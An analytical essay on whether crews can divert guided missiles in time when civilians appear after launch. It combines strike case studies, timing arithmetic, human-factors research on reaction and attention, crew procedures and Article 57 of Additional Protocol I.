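If the video is what it appears to be, it shows that people can sometimes react in time. With 20 seconds left, several people discussed an abort, agreed on one, discovered that their alternate impact point was occupied and found another. They had little time to spare, and the plan to wait until the last second left them even less. If the soldier had noticed the people on the open ground a few seconds later, the crew might have killed bystanders whom the diversion itself had put in danger.

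The published dialogue doesn't quite match the headline. The article says the crew diverted the missile because civilians had entered the area. But in the lines it quotes, the soldiers first talk of aborting because they have lost sight of their target, and they mention other people only when they look at the open ground. Civilians may well have been in view near the building too, as a caption in the article suggests. But a crew that has lost its target has a purely military reason to give up the shot, and it loses little by diverting a missile that would probably miss anyway. The video may not show the harder decision, which is to spare a bystander when the target is still in the crosshairs.

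The article also does not name the weapon or give any evidence from the ground about who was there. It explains that the footage was public because Israel, facing the threat of a UN inquiry, was documenting its operations to show that it was doing everything it could to avoid civilian casualties.

### A drone operator's testimony

Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator on US Predator drones, described a child appearing after launch in an interview with Der Spiegel in December 2012. He said his crew had fired a Hellfire at a mud house in Afghanistan, and he was holding the laser on its roof. With seven seconds left, he could still have diverted the missile, but he saw nobody on the ground. With about three seconds left, a child walked round the corner of the building. After the explosion the child was gone. Bryant and the pilot asked over the chat system whether it had been a child, and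 someone they didn't know replied that it had been a dog.

Bryant's account is one man's testimony about a traumatic event, given after he had left the service, and it should carry less weight than a recording or an official inquiry. He may have misjudged the seconds, and he could not prove what he saw. Yet the account is not self-serving, since he describes his own part in what he believed was a child's death. It is also the clearest case in which the claim about human reaction time holds. With three seconds left, even an operator who was already watching and controlling the laser could do nothing useful. Part of those three seconds had probably passed before he saw the child, because the satellite link delayed the picture.

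If the command centre recorded the child as a dog, the child would not appear in any count of civilian deaths.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Comparing the known successes and failures can't show how often a diversion succeeds, because the cases became public for different reasons. Israel released its video to show that its forces took care. The failures came out through other people, or late, or both. A newspaper discovered the speed of the Grdelica film. The Air Force Inspector General later acknowledged that the first American statements about Kabul were inaccurate, and the first British statement about the Syrian strike left out the motorcyclist.

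Armed forces also tend to find fewer civilian deaths than outsiders do. US officials told Congress and the public that the Kosovo air war had caused 20 to 30 incidents of collateral damage, but Human Rights Watch's *Kosovo* authenticated three to four times as many. The motorcyclist was the first civilian whose death Britain admitted after more than 1,600 strikes in Iraq and Syria. That week, BBC News quoted a coalition source who believed that a British missile had "almost certainly" killed two civilians in Mosul in January 2017.

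The public record doesn't establish that diversions usually fail and that armed forces hide it, because successes can go unreported too. A missile that a crew steers into an empty field leaves no bodies, no wreckage and no reason for a journalist to visit, so most successes may be unknown to the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians appeared after 100 launches and crews diverted 80 of the weapons. If the air force published one video of a success and investigators exposed four of the 20 failures, the public would know of five cases and put the success rate at 20 per cent, when the true rate was 80 per cent. Different numbers could make the public's estimate too high instead.

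A proper count would settle this, but none of the official statements about these strikes mentions one, and Schmitt and King don't give one either. The ICTY committee said it could not examine the Kosovo campaign, in which NATO released 23,614 munitions, bomb by bomb. Modern forces could count more easily, because drones record their strikes and analysts already review the recordings. For each launch after which a civilian appeared, they would need to note how many seconds remained before impact when the person became visible and when somebody noticed, whether the crew tried to divert the weapon, and where it landed. Comparing the two times would show whether crews mostly run out of time or mostly fail to see the person, a question that Grdelica left open.

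## How many seconds does a redirection need?

In the known cases with published figures, crews had about three seconds left (Bryant in Afghanistan), seven (Grdelica) or 20 (Gaza) when the trouble appeared. Whether that is enough depends on how long a redirection takes from start to finish. For a drone crew working over a satellite link it has six steps:

1. The picture of the bystander travels to the operator's screen (image delay).
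2. The operator notices the person and recognises a probable civilian.
3. Someone with authority decides to divert the weapon.
4. The operator moves the laser or gives the steering command.
5. The command travels back (command delay).
6. The weapon moves sideways until it will land far enough away.

No step can begin until the one before it has finished, so the total time is the sum of the step times. Steps 1 and 5 make up the latency, and steps 2 to 4 make up the human response.

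### Latency

Latency depends mostly on where the crew sits. A fighter crew controls its weapon over a direct link, which adds very little delay. A Reaper crew in Nevada works through ground networks and a satellite. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way for such links, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip. Its source is a Dutch report from 2005, so the upper figure may be out of date. *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* (Barua, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, gives a narrower round-trip range of 0.54 to 0.75 seconds. That range includes decryption and routing, but the paper doesn't mention the time needed to compress video.

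A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes roughly 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down. Sending a picture through the satellite and a command back therefore takes almost half a second, however good the equipment is.

Bad equipment can make the delay much longer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, the commander of a Predator squadron said a six-second satellite delay kept pilots in the United States from flying whole missions. The magazine later reported that a new fibre-optic ground terminal at Holloman, a US base that trains drone crews, had cut the lag between a pilot's input and the aircraft's response by as much as four seconds. Both numbers come from servicemen's remarks and are probably rough, but the distance to a satellite can't account for delays that long.

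Satellites in low orbit are much closer, and Barua gives them a round trip of 0.025 to 0.14 seconds. GA-ASI, which makes the Reaper, reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests of such a link on a Reaper showed significantly lower latency. Switching to low orbit would save about half a second on a good modern connection, which is useful but a small part of the total time.

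Latency also makes people less accurate. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with varying delays between their controls and the aircraft. Pilots who knew where they wanted to point the aircraft rolled past the position or stopped short of it. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, the pilots' average score in high-speed fights fell by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind him). Moving a laser spot is much simpler than a dogfight, so this figure doesn't apply to it. But an operator who pushes the spot towards an empty field can overshoot for the same reason, and he must wait another round trip to see whether his correction worked.

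### The human response

Barua allows 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for a trained drone pilot to respond. That is reasonable for correcting a course, where the pilot knows what to look for and what to do, but it is far too short for a post-launch abort, in which someone has to recognise a civilian, remember what the target is worth and check that the alternate impact point is clear.

How long the decision takes also depends on the target. In Just Security, Schmitt and King write that the choice is easy when a target in the middle of a desert has little value and the risk to civilians is serious, but harder when the target is valuable and the risk is slight. They add that the decision belongs to someone senior enough to know these things.

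Thompson explains in *Cleared hot*, an article from a US Air Force public affairs unit, that in drone strikes the sensor operator moves the laser after the controller gives the order. If the controller needs a second to say the order and the operator needs another to understand it, the radio call takes as long as an agile missile might need for its whole turn.

### The weapon's sideways movement

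A weapon that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* for a time *t* moves a distance

d = ½at²

to the side. Turned round, this gives the time it needs to cover a required distance:

t = √(2d/a)

Suppose a missile has to land 40 metres from its target and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. The manoeuvre takes √(2 × 40/20), or 2 seconds. These values, like the other times and accelerations in the example, are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real weapon.

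Latency adds 1.5 seconds, half in each direction, and human response adds 2.5 seconds. A bystander who appears 6 seconds before impact shows up on the screen with 5.25 seconds left. The operator has noticed, decided and acted with 2.75 seconds left, and the command takes effect with 2 seconds left, which is just enough time for the missile to divert 40 metres. If the bystander appears any later, the missile can't divert that far.

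A sensor and computer inside the missile would need no satellite link. If they took 0.5 seconds to detect the person and start the turn, 2.5 seconds of warning would be enough. This assumes that a machine could reliably recognise a civilian within that half second.

| Weapon and shift | Manoeuvre | Warning an operator needs | Warning an onboard system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile (20 m/s²), 40 m | 2.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.5 s |
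| Missile (20 m/s²), 80 m | 2.8 s | 6.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Bomb (5 m/s²), 40 m | 4.0 s | 8.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Bomb (5 m/s²), 80 m | 5.7 s | 9.7 s | 6.2 s |

Manoeuvre time grows with the square root of the distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the time by only about 1.4. A bomb with a quarter of the missile's agility needs twice as long for the same distance. The onboard system is 3.5 seconds faster than the operator in every row, because the manoeuvre itself takes the same time whichever of them orders it.

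The formula can also be applied to the argument about Grdelica, where the crew had about seven seconds and no satellite delay. If the crew had responded within 2.5 seconds, and their bomb had turned like the one in the table, it would have moved about 50 metres off its original path in the remaining 4.5 seconds. That is probably too little to protect a train from such a heavy bomb. On these invented figures, a more alert crew might have reduced the number of deaths but could hardly have prevented them all.

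### A motorcycle and a doorway

A bystander's speed, ignored so far, makes a large difference. Suppose a motorcyclist travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) will reach the target at the moment of impact, much as the civilian whom a British Reaper killed in Syria in 2018 may have done. If the missile kills anyone within 40 metres, the rider enters that circle 2.7 seconds before impact. If the operator reacts only then, his command arrives 1.3 seconds after the explosion.

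To save the rider, the operator has to start redirecting the missile when 6 seconds remain and the motorcycle is 90 metres away. Nobody is in danger yet at that point, so he has to predict that the rider won't stop or turn off. If he is wrong, he has given up the strike unnecessarily. He also needs to see more than 50 metres on each side of the target, because with that view the motorcycle would appear with only 3.3 seconds left.

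The onboard system can wait for the rider to enter the circle, but with only about 0.2 seconds to spare. A motorcycle at 20 metres per second would enter 2 seconds before impact, so the onboard system would have to predict its path too. With the slower bomb, the system would have to predict even the original rider's path.

A pedestrian jogging at 3 metres per second enters the circle more than 13 seconds before reaching the target, which gives an attentive operator twice the time he needs. On these figures, the claim that humans are too slow is therefore wrong for people on foot in open ground, though it holds for the motorcycle unless the operator predicts well.

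But a pedestrian may be hidden until the last moment. If someone steps out of a doorway right beside the target 2 seconds before impact, the operator's command comes 2 seconds too late. The onboard system starts its turn with 1.5 seconds left and moves the missile 22.5 metres, but the person is still inside the lethal circle. If the doorway is 30 metres from the target, the missile only has to move 10 metres directly away from the doorway to be 40 metres from the person. That takes 1 second, so the onboard system succeeds.

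### Does a longer flight help?

Schmitt and King give flight times from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on weapon type, release height and distance to the target. In Fighter Sweep's *30 seconds to live* (2018), Peter Lee recalls a Reaper strike in which about 30 seconds passed between launch and impact. All of these flight times are well above the times in the table.

Schmitt and King point out that a longer flight gives the operator more time to react but also gives civilians more time to walk in. They do not say which effect is larger, but a simple calculation gives a fairly clear answer. Suppose that, on average, one person enters the lethal circle every ten minutes and stays there. Someone would then enter during about five in 100 launches with a 30-second flight, and about ten in 100 with a 60-second flight. In both cases, someone would enter during the last 6 seconds, too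 late for an operator to react, in one launch in 100.

A crew that never missed a chance to save someone would therefore kill one bystander per 100 launches with either flight time. If it missed half of the people it could have saved, it would kill three with the short flight and between five and six with the long one. The extra seconds of a longer flight mainly help the crew avoid people who arrive during those seconds.

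A longer flight can help someone who was hidden in the area at launch, say under a tree, and then steps into view. It also gives the crew more time to realise that they have the wrong target. Even so, a crew that can watch the target right up to release should generally prefer a short flight to a longer one that leaves time to abort.

If arrivals are again spread evenly over a 30-second flight, 80 per cent come early enough for the operator in the missile example, about 12 per cent come early enough only for the onboard system, and 8 per cent are too late for either. With a 60-second flight the shares are roughly 90, 6 and 4 per cent. These figures overstate what the operator can do, because they assume that he responds in 2.5 seconds every time. But the machine's quicker reaction helps only with people who appear in one interval of 3.5 seconds, so most of what it could add would have to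 come from noticing people whom the operator overlooks.

### How far away is far enough?

The 40 metres in the example stand for the weapon's lethal radius, which varies widely. An attack on the southern Iranian city of Lamerd gives an idea of how large it can be. At least three missiles exploded over the city on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian deaths in war, lists 22 people killed, including at least seven children.

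Airwars concluded that people had died up to 50 metres from where the missiles detonated, according to the Associated Press' *New US ‘pinpoint’ missile raises civilian risk concerns after deadly Iran strikes*. The victim at 50 metres was a two-year-old girl playing in her yard. Airwars located her house from a video that showed its front gate, and measured the distance to the blast. It also found damage to a school about 170 metres from another explosion. The Associated Press checked the lethal distance itself, using security camera footage to locate the detonations and Iranian media reports to locate the deaths.

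Airwars identified the weapon as the American Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), which bursts in the air and scatters tens of thousands of tungsten pellets. Six weapons experts told the Associated Press they agreed. US Central Command said in March that its forces had launched no strikes into Lamerd or within 30 miles of it, and that the footage looked more like an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile, according to Outlook India's *US PrSM Missile May Have Killed 21 Civilians In Iran’s Lamerd*. All six experts whom Thomas, Sardarizadeh and Jalali (2026) consulted for BBC Verify disputed that the missile was a Hoveyzeh. Central Command repeated its denial when the Associated Press put Airwars' findings to it.

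Who fired matters little to how much time there is for a redirection. If the measurements are right, a missile of some kind killed a child 50 metres away. Nobody has reported an attempt to divert any of the missiles at Lamerd, and the case is useful here only for the distances.

The missile in the example would need 2.2 seconds to shift its impact by 50 metres, hardly more than before. To keep the school out of reach as well, it would have to shift its impact by 170 metres. That takes 4.1 seconds, and an operator would need just over 8 seconds of warning. The sluggish bomb would take 8.2 seconds for the turn alone, so its operator would need about 12 seconds of warning.

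Neither distance is a sharp boundary. Not everyone within 50 metres died, and one of the experts, Trevor Ball, told the Associated Press that the weapon kills people outdoors without a wall to protect them. A crew that wants to be safe has to plan for people in the open.

The wider a weapon spreads its fragments, the more empty space a crew has to find, and that space grows faster than the time needed to redirect the weapon. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,900 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. Doubling the radius quadruples the area. In a town, a weapon that spreads fragments this widely may have time to turn but no clear ground within reach.

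### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the weapon reaches its full sideways acceleration at once and keeps it until impact. A real weapon has to move its fins and turn its nose first, and a hard turn slows it. A laser-guided weapon also has to keep detecting the laser spot. *JP 3-09.3*, the Joint Chiefs' close air support manual, warns that if the laser does not mark the target for long enough, the seeker may lose its lock and the weapon's flight becomes unpredictable. An operator who jerks the spot 40 metres to the side may therefore lose control of the missile.

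A weapon that comes in at a shallow angle can need less time, because a small upward correction carries it well beyond the target. At 30 degrees to the ground, raising the flight path by 20 metres, measured at right angles to the path, moves the impact about 40 metres further on. The missile in the example would then need around 1.4 seconds instead of 2. This works only if the ground beyond the target is clear.

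The arithmetic also depends on a clear picture, a working link and permission to divert. The alternate impact point must stay empty too, and people run from explosions. A resident who checked security cameras in Lamerd told the Iranian agency Fars that the three blasts came within 31 seconds, and several accounts in Airwars' record describe children running for the exits of the sports ground after the first. People could have filled an empty area before the next missile arrived.

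Finally, the budget uses a single number for each step, but real delays vary. If 2.5 seconds is the typical human response, about half of responses take longer, and an operator who gets exactly 6 seconds of warning will fail about half the time. The link's delay varies much less. Barua puts the typical fluctuation at 20 to 60 milliseconds for satellites in low orbit, whereas a person looking at the wrong part of the screen can easily lose several seconds.

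## Why do trained operators notice or act too late?

The missile example allowed an operator 2.5 seconds to notice a bystander, decide and act. Experiments suggest that this is enough for someone who has seen the danger and knows what to do, but trained people surprisingly often look straight at a danger without seeing it.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that times drone crews diverting a weapon. The evidence comes from studies of drivers, police officers, airline pilots and people watching security cameras, whose tasks each resemble part of the crew's job.

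### Reacting to a danger already in view

In a simple reaction, a person gives one response to one signal, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. In a choice reaction, the person first has to work out what the signal is or which response it calls for. Active Response Training, a firearms instructor's blog that reports police research second-hand, gives an average of 0.25 seconds for a simple reaction to a threat and 0.56 seconds when the officer has to decide whether an object is a gun or a phone. These figures are rough, but that one easy decision more than doubles the time. A sensor operator has to make several harder decisions, such as whether a shape is a civilian and whether the alternate impact point is clear.

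Being ready does not remove the delay. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) had police officers aim their guns at a suspect who held a gun pointing down and then either surrendered or tried to shoot. When he tried to shoot, the officers generally could not fire first.

Driving studies measure responses to things people do not expect. According to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, accident investigators allow 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for a driver to brake and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, sometimes more, to steer. Steering is closer to the operator's task because the driver's hands are already on the wheel, as the operator's hand is already on the control that moves the laser.

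These times start when the driver should have recognised the danger. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* puts the thinking that follows at 0.45 seconds on average, and at no more than 0.58 seconds for all but the slowest 2 per cent of drivers. Those figures are for a driver who is looking directly at the hazard, and one who has to find it first needs longer.

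*Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives an average response time of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds for ordinary driving. Response times vary more when a pedestrian suddenly appears than when a driver is following another car. Road designers therefore assume 2.5 seconds, to allow for slow or surprised drivers.

The missile example also uses 2.5 seconds. But a driver who sees a child in the road knows he should brake, while a crew member may still have to weigh harm to the child against the value of hitting the target. So 2.5 seconds is reasonable for an operator who knew before launch what would justify an abort, but optimistic for one who did not.

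### Cancelling an action that has begun

A crew that diverts a missile also has to abandon what it was trying to do a moment earlier. Psychologists measure this ability with the stop-signal task. *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance* describes a version in which an arrow points left or right and the participant presses the matching key. In a quarter of the trials, a tone sounds shortly after the arrow appears, and the participant has to hold back the press. The computer plays the tone 50 milliseconds later after each success and 50 milliseconds sooner after each failure, until the participant fails half the time.

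When someone fails to stop half the time, pressing and stopping finish at about the same moment, so researchers can work out how long stopping takes. Suppose someone usually presses 500 milliseconds after the arrow appears, and fails to stop half the time when the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow. Stopping must then take about 250 milliseconds.

Researchers have also set the task on a simulated battlefield. In *Global Neural Activities Changes under Human Inhibitory Control Using Translational Scenario*, participants looked through a sniper's scope, clicked to shoot an enemy, and had to hold fire if a hostage appeared. A similar experiment, *Prediction of Human Inhibition Brain Function with Inter-Subject and Intra-Subject Variability*, used 20 volunteers with no experience of the task, so police officers tested in other studies are a closer match for trained operators.

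*Why So Many Shots Fired*, an article from the police-training company Lexipol, describes the Force Science Institute's laboratory tests of 102 experienced officers. Some officers stopped shooting as soon as they got the signal, while the slowest pulled the trigger six more times. At four shots a second, six shots take about a second and a half. According to an article on Police1, a trade news site, stopping generally takes longer in the middle of rapid fire.

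A sensor operator has a harder job than these officers because he has to end one movement and begin another. If he only stops adjusting the laser, the missile will probably still land on or near the target. He also has little reason to expect a stop signal on any given strike, whereas people in a stop-signal experiment know that one is coming.

Still, all these delays are short. If they were the only problem, a crew with ten seconds of warning and an agile missile would nearly always succeed.

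### Looking at a person without seeing them

People who concentrate on one thing often fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, tested 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored security cameras and 87 civilians who never had. Everyone watched film of an alley and described anything suspicious aloud. Near the end, while four actors staged a quarrel, a drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman walked in at the back and stayed in view for nine seconds. She put down a suspicious parcel in one version of the film and wore a pirate costume in the other.

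Afterwards, 66 per cent of the participants failed to report the woman correctly. Fewer missed the parcel version than the pirate version, presumably because they were looking for security threats, but the figure for the parcel was still 55 per cent. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and people who had watched for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for two. The woman was easy enough to see that when the researchers asked 20 other people to look for her, all 20 found her.

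Some participants had noticed something, including one who remembered a man with a saxophone. If any mention of a figure in the background counts as noticing, only 24 per cent missed the woman with the parcel. That is arguably the right count for a missile crew, which mainly needs to know that somebody has walked in. But the 24 per cent comes from a questionnaire after the film, and a crew needs the warning while the missile is in the air. While the film was running, 54 per cent of those watching the parcel version said nothing about her.

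In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser (2017) had police trainees and officers deal with a driver who had supposedly ignored a stop sign and had a gun in full view on the dashboard. Of the 100 trainees, 58 per cent failed to notice the gun, as did 33 per cent of the 75 officers, who averaged 12 years of patrol experience. Experience seems to have helped, though the officers were also older than the trainees. It may help only in the job where a person acquired it. The officers had presumably stopped many real cars, whereas the soldiers had learned what to look for at military sites, not in an alley.

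A much smaller experiment, which Simons and Schlosser also describe, is more like aborting a missile strike. Four airline pilots were landing in a simulator when they came out of low cloud with another jet on the runway ahead. Two never saw it and landed. The other two tried to abort the landing, but too late. Four pilots are too few to give a failure rate, but a missile crew can fail in the same two ways.

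Even people searching for hazards overlook some. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a test in which participants looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether driving there was safe. Ten per cent failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half failed to report an adult or child standing close to it. A crew might similarly overlook someone standing beside the target, even if they would spot someone running towards it.

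People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated luggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cited by Näsholm and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30 per cent when only one trial in 100 did. If bystanders appear after only a few launches in 100, most crews will have watched nearly all their strikes without a bystander arriving.

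These percentages don't transfer directly to drone crews, because crews know that civilians may appear and several people usually watch the same video. But a bystander may be only a few pale pixels on an infrared picture, and may be visible for less than nine seconds. *Examining cognition in action* reports that laboratory tests of attention predicted performance on combat-like tasks in augmented reality, so such tests have some bearing on military work. It would be rash to assume either that crews miss half of all bystanders or that they see everyone on the screen.

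### What occupies the crew during the flight

In a Reaper crew, the person who can divert the missile probably has the least attention to spare. The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the flying manual for the Reaper, requires a sensor operator to run the laser during a live attack. After launch, the operator has to keep the crosshairs precisely on the target, according to MilitarySpot, a military news site. Psychologists use this sort of absorbing task to produce inattentional blindness.

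Precise aiming also favours a zoomed-in picture, which leaves out the street from which someone may arrive. One camera cannot zoom in and show a wider view at the same time. Jones (2021), in *‘People’s Lives Are in Your Hands’*, explains that analysts watching the video can ask the sensor operator for a closer or a wider shot.

Extra watchers add little if they all look at the same car and already believe that it carries a bomb. James Gonzalez, a former sensor operator, told Jones that "multiple eyes" had watched every engagement he took part in. But on the day of the 2021 strike, as many as six Reapers were over Kabul with their operators focused on one car, and the operators still missed the child.

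Hours of watching can strengthen such a belief. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* reports that ordinary actions, such as picking up a laptop bag, counted against the driver. Micah Zenko, a political scientist, told the magazine that warnings of another attack had primed everyone to look for a car bomb, and that having little time to decide encourages mental shortcuts. The inspector general recommended steps to reduce confirmation bias and improve communication. Zenko said investigators had recommended the same things after earlier strikes.

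A Predator crew following a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 was much less receptive to reports of a child than to a report of a possible weapon, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a scholar's blog post. Analysts known as screeners were watching the video and sending the crew text messages about what they saw. At 5.34 in the morning they reported a possible weapon, and the pilot immediately passed this on to a gunship and to the controller on the ground. At 5.36 they reported at least one child near a vehicle, and a minute later they added that the child was helping to load it.

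A crew can see a bystander in time and still take him for a fighter. In Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes*, a sensor operator zooms in on the passengers in a pick-up and sees no weapons. The pilot says the men hide them under their clothes, so the closer look does not correct the crew's assumptions.

### Passing on the warning

Reporting a child by text chat is slow because a screener has to type the message, and somebody in the crew has to look away from the target, read it and repeat it aloud. Speech is faster, but at four or five syllables a second, saying "abort" three times still takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds.

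Under the US Air Force manual, crews keep the voice channel free by limiting their talk to flight-critical information during critical phases of flight and allowing as few people as possible into the control station. The sensor operator must tell the pilot immediately about other aircraft, worsening weather or high ground. A duty to report an unexpected person near the target would fit easily into that list. The weapons delivery checklists, which are in separate tactical manuals, one of them secret, may already include it.

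Even after a clear warning, the crew may not know whether it has the authority to act. In Just Security, Schmitt and King quote the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which generally bars subordinates from cancelling an attack merely because they disagree with the commander about proportionality. But under the same manual, subordinate commanders and those who authorise attacks should promptly report new information about civilians or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel the attack. The manual gives the example of aircrews that redirected a munition.

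Both rules are sensible, but in the last seconds a crew may struggle to tell which one applies. Suppose a woman appears at a window with 12 seconds left. Diverting the missile overrules the commander if he already took her into account when he approved the strike, but if he didn't, she is new information. Asking him could use up the 12 seconds. Schmitt and King argue that subordinates should generally have the authority to act on new information, especially when the commander cannot follow what is happening. That is a good default, but the crew still has to work out whether the woman is new information.

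### What practice can shorten

Practice can reduce how long people take to work out what they are looking at and what to do about it, if the training resembles the job. It can do little to shorten the quarter of a second that a simple reaction takes, or the time needed to say a word.

General brain training does not seem to be enough. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects* reports a randomised trial in which participants used online training to practise suppressing unwanted responses. They improved on a similar laboratory test, but not on a task where they had to decide whether to shoot.

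More realistic training has done better. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, seven of 24 participants shot an unarmed person in a test before a course of simulated confrontations with non-lethal ammunition, and none did so when tested afterwards. The study had no control group, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the improvement. *Shoot or Don't Shoot* compared two groups of police cadets who used live ammunition. Those taught where to look and what to attend to became better at deciding whether to shoot, while those given traditional firearms training became better at hitting a target quickly. According to *When failure is not an option*, people can learn to control their gaze significantly better in one or a few sessions.

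The equivalent for a drone crew would be a simulator in which, after some launches, someone walks into view at an unpredictable moment while the operator is holding the laser on a target. The recordings would also show how long crews take to respond and how often they miss the person. One such course might not be enough, because the luggage experiment suggests that a crew that then flies 50 strikes without seeing a bystander may stop expecting one.

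### What to settle before launch

An agreed abort word lets the speaker call for an abort without first having to describe, for example, someone coming out of a house. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require a code with the word if the radio is secure, which also helps bystanders because nobody has to remember a code in the last ten seconds. If the radio is not secure, the controller should read the code back beforehand. The agreed word saves perhaps a second or two, and only after someone has seen the bystander.

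Choosing the alternate impact point before launch probably saves more time, because the operator doesn't have to search for empty ground and only has to decide whether to move the laser. Somebody still has to watch the alternate point, because people may turn up there, as they did in Gaza.

Letting the crew decide when to divert the missile removes a radio call, but it works best with a clear condition. A crew told only to use good judgement about civilians has to guess what to do about a woman at the window, so a better instruction is to divert for anyone except the two men already counted. This will cause some unnecessary aborts, for example when the newcomer turns out to be another fighter. A commander may accept that for an ordinary target but not for a rare one, so he should choose before launch. He should also keep the instruction short, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that long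 or hurried briefings reduce a crew's awareness of the situation.

None of this helps unless someone notices the bystander, so the most valuable precaution is probably a second observer with a wide view whose only job is to look for people arriving. The US Air Force already uses part of this idea for take-off and landing, when the sensor operator must select a different camera from the pilot's.

An observer's warning takes time, but a crew with an observer should still save far more bystanders than an operator alone. The agile missile in the earlier example flies for 30 seconds, and bystanders are equally likely to arrive at any moment. An operator alone needs 6 seconds of warning, so 80 per cent of bystanders arrive early enough. If he notices 45 per cent of those, the rate for the woman with the parcel, he saves 36 per cent of all bystanders. An observer who has to call out adds about 2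 seconds, so only 73 per cent arrive early enough. But if the observer notices 90 per cent of those, an assumed figure, the crew saves 66 per cent of all bystanders. He is unlikely to do so well if he has spent the previous eight hours watching the target with everyone else.

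## What does the law require, and where may the missile be sent?

A crew that sees a bystander in time still has to know whether it must divert the missile and where it may lawfully send it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, answers the first question fairly clearly. The article does not mention weapons that change course in flight, and lawyers disagree about where a crew may send a diverted missile.

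### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan an attack or decide on it must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Under the proportionality rule, they must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

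Under paragraph 2(b), which contains the most important duty after launch, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The paragraph does not specify who must act, but in Just Security, Schmitt and King apply it to anyone who has the authority to order a diversion or who controls the weapon. On that reading, the duty can fall on both the commander and the sensor operator holding the laser.

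"Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. *Scenario 27*, a legal case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, also uses this definition. The duty to cancel an attack does not contain the word "feasible", but a crew can only cancel an attack it can still stop. Once a plain JDAM has left the aircraft, the crew cannot stop it and so cannot comply.

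The word "apparent" limits the duty further. If a crew overlooks a bystander, the danger has arguably not become apparent to it, and the tribunal committee on Grdelica did not consider the failure to recognise the train a basis for an investigation. The duty of constant care partly covers such cases, because it applies throughout an operation and, according to CCDCOE, requires more as the risk to civilians rises. A force that launches beside a busy road without assigning anyone to watch it might breach that duty even if its crew never saw anyone.

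Information also has to reach someone who can use it. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports that a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the first hours of the 2026 war and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. Unnamed defence officials said the US government had intelligence that a former military building had become a school, but the strike's planners never received it. Recent Tomahawks can take new coordinates in flight, but this helps only if the controllers know there is a reason to send them. If the officials are right, the legal question is mainly whether the planners did everything feasible to verify the target before launch.

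### A bystander does not automatically stop the attack

A crew does not have to divert a missile just because a civilian arrives. Suppose a missile is ten seconds from an officer who is directing artillery fire on a town, and a man walks into the lethal radius. His death would probably not be excessive compared with stopping the artillery, so the crew would not have to cancel the strike. If a bus with 40 passengers pulls up instead, they very likely would have to cancel. If the target is a lone sentry, the presence of one passer-by may be enough to require cancelling.

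The treaty gives no numbers for any of this, and the crew has to judge as a reasonable person in its position would. The US Law of War Manual, quoted in another Just Security article, applies the same proportionality test to hurried attacks as to planned ones. If the crew can't tell whether the man is a civilian, Article 50 requires it to consider him one.

Attackers arguably have a wider duty to divert a missile when doing so would sacrifice little. Suppose the man's death would not be excessive, but the target is a parked lorry that the same aircraft could hit ten minutes later. Paragraph 2(b) does not apply, but the duty to minimise harm arguably does, since sparing him would mean only losing one missile and a short delay. Article 57 ties that duty to the planners' choice of weapons and methods, so it is an awkward fit for a decision made in mid-flight, but the duty of constant care has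 no such limit. The US manual gives this reading some support. In a passage that Schmitt and King quote, its list of feasible precautions includes cancelling an attack because of "new information raising concerns of expected civilian casualties", and the phrase does not require the casualties to be excessive.

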